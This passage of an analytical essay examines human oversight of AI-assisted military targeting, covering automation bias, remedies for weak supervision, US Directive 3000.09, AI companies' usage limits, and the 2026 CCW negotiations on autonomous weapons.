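Careful checking would also have prevented few of the deaths that the rules allowed. According to an NZ Herald article, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military told reporters that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death to kill a high-level terrorist. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, cited in the same article, says the limit rose to about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. The military says its assessments follow the law. If the limit was 15, an officer could identify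 the target correctly, check every figure and still approve a strike expected to kill a dozen civilians.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83% of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. That figure does not show how many died because of a software error, a hurried check or a permissive limit.

### Faster targeting in later wars

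The United States made extensive use of Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps identify targets, in its 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues report that the system gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier work with Maven, a team of 20 had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures show how much faster preparation has become, but they don't measure how long anyone spent checking a target.

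Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting such systems faster than they test them, so in practice they are testing them on the battlefield. A supervisor who doesn't know how often a system errs can hardly judge how far to trust it.

Shereshevsky argues that an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule if it attacked every lawful target an AI system found. He and Yuval Shany point out that the law allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and that armies leave many alone, partly for lack of capacity. In his example, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. As he says, the argument is theoretical, and nobody knows how much less destruction Gaza would have suffered without the software.

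### What weak supervision means for each side

Governments often say that civilians are protected because a human approves each strike. The Patriot shootdowns and the reports from Gaza suggest that this approval can mean very little. Heyns and O'Connell could reply that they asked for deliberation, not just approval. But deliberation takes time and independent information, and an army that supplied both would lose much of the speed it bought the software to gain.

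Holbrook's results support Sharkey's objection that people tend to approve whatever a computer suggests. But the cadets and the Israeli personnel behaved better than Sharkey would expect, so it seems too strong to say that human approval always fails.

The same evidence is a problem for supporters of autonomy, even though Arkin could use it to argue that human checks add little and that removing them would cause few additional civilian deaths. His own design relies on a person who can stop an attack, and a weak supervisor would often fail to do so. The machine would then have to be reliable enough to work alone, which is much harder to show.

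Heller's proposal that people choose targets before the battle would avoid the panic of a Patriot crew. It would not by itself prevent what Lavender's users described, because their problem was apparently that they had too little time for each name, not that they were in danger.

A poor supervisor can still be useful. If a machine picks the wrong target in 4% of attacks and a human stops half of those, 2% remain. But an army may accept a less accurate machine because a human is supervising it. If that machine picked the wrong target in 10% of attacks, the same supervisor would leave 5%, which is more than the 4% from the better machine with no supervisor.

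### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training has the most encouraging evidence of any remedy. The cadets, who learn about AI at West Point, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But they did much better in the practice rounds and had chosen a military career, so the experiment can't show that the training caused the difference. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

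The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing situations that include surprises. This makes sense because reliable machines can make supervisors careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An army could also plant false targets among the real ones, with the weapons disconnected, to measure how many its officers catch.

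Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or to show the advice only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A forced delay probably helps only if the officer can use it to look at evidence that did not come from the machine.

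The Israeli experiment suggests that explanations may help people judge advice. But they also removed the reluctance to approve the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only if the strikes are justified. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Armies could also require a second person to check each target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and each reviewer catches half the errors. One reviewer leaves 50 errors, and two independent reviewers leave 25. If both rely on the same faulty phone data, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the number left may stay close to 50.

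A strict outside check can also be too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, and the Patriot units made no more launches in that war.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many targets each officer may approve. If a proper check takes five minutes, the limit would be 12 an hour. An army whose software proposed 180 an hour would then need 15 officers, or some targets would have to wait. A limit would also slow the growth in lawful destruction that worries Shereshevsky. He suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes planned with AI, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. None of the experiments described here varied the number of targets per officer,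 so there is no direct evidence of how well a limit would work. A limit would be dangerous for a battery facing a salvo of missiles, but an army planning to bomb a house usually has time for a five-minute check.

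## Human control in national policy and treaty talks

No treaty specifies how carefully a person must check what an autonomous weapon attacks, so each army sets its own standard. Governments have been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade whether to agree on a common standard.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Since 2012 it has required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care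 and in line with the laws of war, but does not require them to control it by hand.

An officer can therefore satisfy the directive without considering any particular target. This standard is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's view that the decisive moment is the commander's order, and it requires less than Article 36 or Sharkey do. The directive also sets no maximum time or area. Tests must show that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. A drone searching 100 square kilometres for 24 hours could pass if the commander intended that.

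The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Some weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against attacking objects
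- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The directive exempts autonomous weapons from approval only for attacks on objects, so a machine that selects people needs approval. But the directive does not forbid such a machine. O'Connell would require a person to decide near the time of a killing, and none of the officials who approve the machine does so.

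The 2023 revision kept the central phrase. It also requires that people be able to switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, and that an army retest any weapon whose behaviour it changes through machine learning. These requirements partly address O'Connell's worry about weapons that learn new targets. Congress has since required the department to report changes to the directive and waivers of the review, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026.

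### Limits set by AI companies

Suppliers can add limits of their own. In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to change terms of use that prohibited mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's rival OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement with the military under which its models reportedly will not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required.

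The effect of OpenAI's condition depends on whose requirements it refers to. The directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so if the agreement refers to existing US policy, the condition may rule out very little. Anthropic's limit is clearer, but it still seems to allow a model to recommend targets to an officer who approves them after a glance. The US military continued to use Claude during its war against Iran.

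### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended this approach since 2021. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for a ban on targeting people and asked states to start negotiating a treaty in 2027. The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

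Each part of the proposal takes up an argument from the wider debate, but rarely all of it:

| Element | Closest argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | O'Connell's warning about systems that keep learning | She would also ban predictable ones |
| No weapons that target people | Heyns's view that machines should not decide who dies | By 2017 he could accept some under meaningful human control |
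| Only military objectives by nature | Heyns's doubts about machines' ability to understand context | Arkin hopes robots will learn to deal with people too |
| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | O'Connell's demand for a decision near the time of killing | The proposal sets no fixed maximum |
| Supervision and a way to step in | O'Connell's power to abort, and the stop control in Arkin's design | Neither Arkin nor the Red Cross wants a human to approve every shot |

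This proposal would conflict most with Arkin's position, because a ban on targeting people would outlaw the robot he hopes for, however well it performed. It would also conflict with Heyns's position to a lesser extent, because it would outlaw his small weapon that attacks only the enemy commander in a building.

The rule about targets is meant to reduce the risk of attacking protected civilian objects. The Red Cross told the experts that a tank is much less likely to turn out to be such an object than something that became a target through its use or location. A petrol station can become a military objective only through an army's use of it, so the rule would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia if the drone chose its own target, as Ukrainian experts believe.

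The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could comply with the principle of distinction. But it holds that some human control is indispensable because proportionality depends on values and on interpreting the situation. Heyns took a similar position in 2013, though he was less confident that the weapons could comply with distinction.

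### Where governments stand

Russia comes closest to Arkin's argument about results. At a meeting on 8 September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that autonomous weapons have big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form it takes. Arkin is more cautious than Russia and supports a moratorium.

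Israel also considers existing law sufficient. In the experts' debate a few days earlier, it wanted the text to require a lawful outcome without prescribing who decides. Anderson and Waxman defend much the same view, which Heyns and O'Connell reject.

Britain told the experts that human control is only one of several kinds of control an army needs, and that human judgment about the law matters most. This is weaker than the British minister's promise in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. According to reports of the March session, the United States opposed the words "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

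China's position is harder to classify. It said that human control should be the core of the text and that judgment is part of control. This resembles the position of the states that want a treaty, but China objected to listing limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate. Without such limits, human control could mean little more than a decision to launch the weapon.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, an additional treaty attached to the convention. Belgium reminded the experts that it and many others had first asked for *meaningful* human control. It considered "human judgment and control" already a compromise.

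### The experts' text, clause by clause

The phrase had changed several times before the final session. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In early September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain small errors, shows how states argued over this wording and the surrounding paragraphs.

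The first paragraph of the text required armies to use the weapons in accordance with applicable international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Israel wanted to mention only humanitarian law. Pakistan, Ukraine and Bangladesh wanted the broader wording, partly because it brings in rules on state responsibility. Heyns would have sided with them, since his argument relies on the human right to life. The United States suggested "international law applicable in armed conflict", and the chair later summarised the adopted text in those terms. Norway thought that phrase would still cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war, so the wording probably postpones the disagreement.

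According to the next paragraph, control and human judgment are needed to uphold the law. Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that calling only judgment human might lead someone to conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway also disliked the change but was willing to accept it if the rest of the text made clear that humans must be able to direct and limit the weapon.

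The same paragraph let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that this would make one decision before launch enough. Pakistan pointed out that a state could meet the requirement by judging in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel had the opposite worry, that a human might have to make a new determination for every use.

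Ireland proposed that people must be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it off. Norway did not think the Irish wording required constant control. It read the wording to mean that if the law requires a new judgment when circumstances change, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

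This is largely O'Connell's dispute with Schmitt and Thurnher, restated in treaty language. A drone that searches for a day without a radio link could satisfy the chair's wording if the officer had good grounds for expecting lawful attacks, but it would probably fail Ireland's. Norway's reading seems the best of the three because it lets a missile pass its point of no return but still counts against a long search where civilians come and go.

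Under another paragraph, the human control required depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. Sri Lanka feared that armies would invoke context to lower the standard during a war. The American word "appropriate" carries the same risk.

**Measures.** The last of the four paragraphs listed ways to exercise control. The table shows what states wanted to change.

| Measure in the chair's proposal | Proposals to strengthen it | Proposals to weaken it |
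|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal duties and ethical considerations | Sri Lanka thought this required real-time control | Israel would have dropped the human assessment from this clause |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale | Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks | China would have kept only the types of target |
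| No substantial change to the mission unless a human makes or authorises it | Belgium wanted that human to be someone operating the system, not, say, the manufacturer's employee | Israel would have forbidden only changes that break the law |
| A way to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner | Sri Lanka thought this required real-time control too | The United States would have required this only where feasible, once the weapon no longer served its purpose |

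Norway wanted to require some kind of new authorisation after a weapon had carried out a set number of attacks, which is close to Article 36's demand for fresh human judgment. Denmark was glad that the chair had removed the number.

States also disagreed about whether these measures were duties or examples. The Red Cross called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, and noted that the text set no maximum area or time. Israel and Australia would not accept that every measure applies in all circumstances. The United States considered three things always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack where feasible. Norway praised the chair for an introductory sentence that called the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

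By the chair's account, the adopted text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, rather than simply banning unpredictable weapons. When an earlier version was discussed, one delegation said that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, according to a United Nations transcript. This test is sensible, but two armies could apply it to the same drone and reach different conclusions.

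The draft also stated that accountability cannot pass to machines. Another United Nations transcript records Peru welcoming this point. Heyns and Sparrow would agree, but the principle does not identify which human should be held accountable for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

### What the experts left out

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. It also wanted a ban on targeting people but was prepared to leave that to later negotiations. The draft became weaker instead. On 3 September, according to the United Nations, the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that no army could use lawfully. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing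 obligations.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. At the meeting on 8 September, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the missing elements included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

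The legal status of human control also remained unsettled. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the December draft moved the clause on control from the section on existing humanitarian law to one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. But another United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. Australia had said that control is a means of obeying the law, not a separate obligation.

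This counts against the view, held by Asaro and by O'Connell in her 2023 article, that the law already requires a human to make the decision to kill. If it did, one would expect more states to say so. The Red Cross takes a middle position, arguing that existing law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in each attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept most of that argument.

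### Two more years

By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

The parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November, and the talks ran into the morning of 21 November. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement on negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers the weapons.

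The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026) was also unimpressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

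The new mandate is a modest advance because the experts, who previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, now have to write the instrument itself. Before the conference, Austria had warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, while the United States had asked for several more years to work on legal and technical details. The result is nearer to what the United States wanted. States that oppose binding rules can help draft the text and still refuse to give it legal force in 2028.

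Most states that have taken a position appear to want more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, although JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" such an instrument. Being open to an instrument is a weaker commitment than supporting one, and some of those states might insist on terms that others would reject.

The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, so no single state can block it there. Its disarmament committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of these years:

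| Year | Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia opposed all three resolutions in the committee, while the United States voted for the first two and against the third. The full Assembly later adopted all three. The resolutions asked for reports, consultations and progress towards negotiations, so states that voted in favour did not necessarily support a ban.

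A majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations without the consent of Russia or the United States. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the convention, because rival forums could deepen divisions. A treaty made outside the convention could be stricter about human control, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those most likely to use autonomous weapons might not join.
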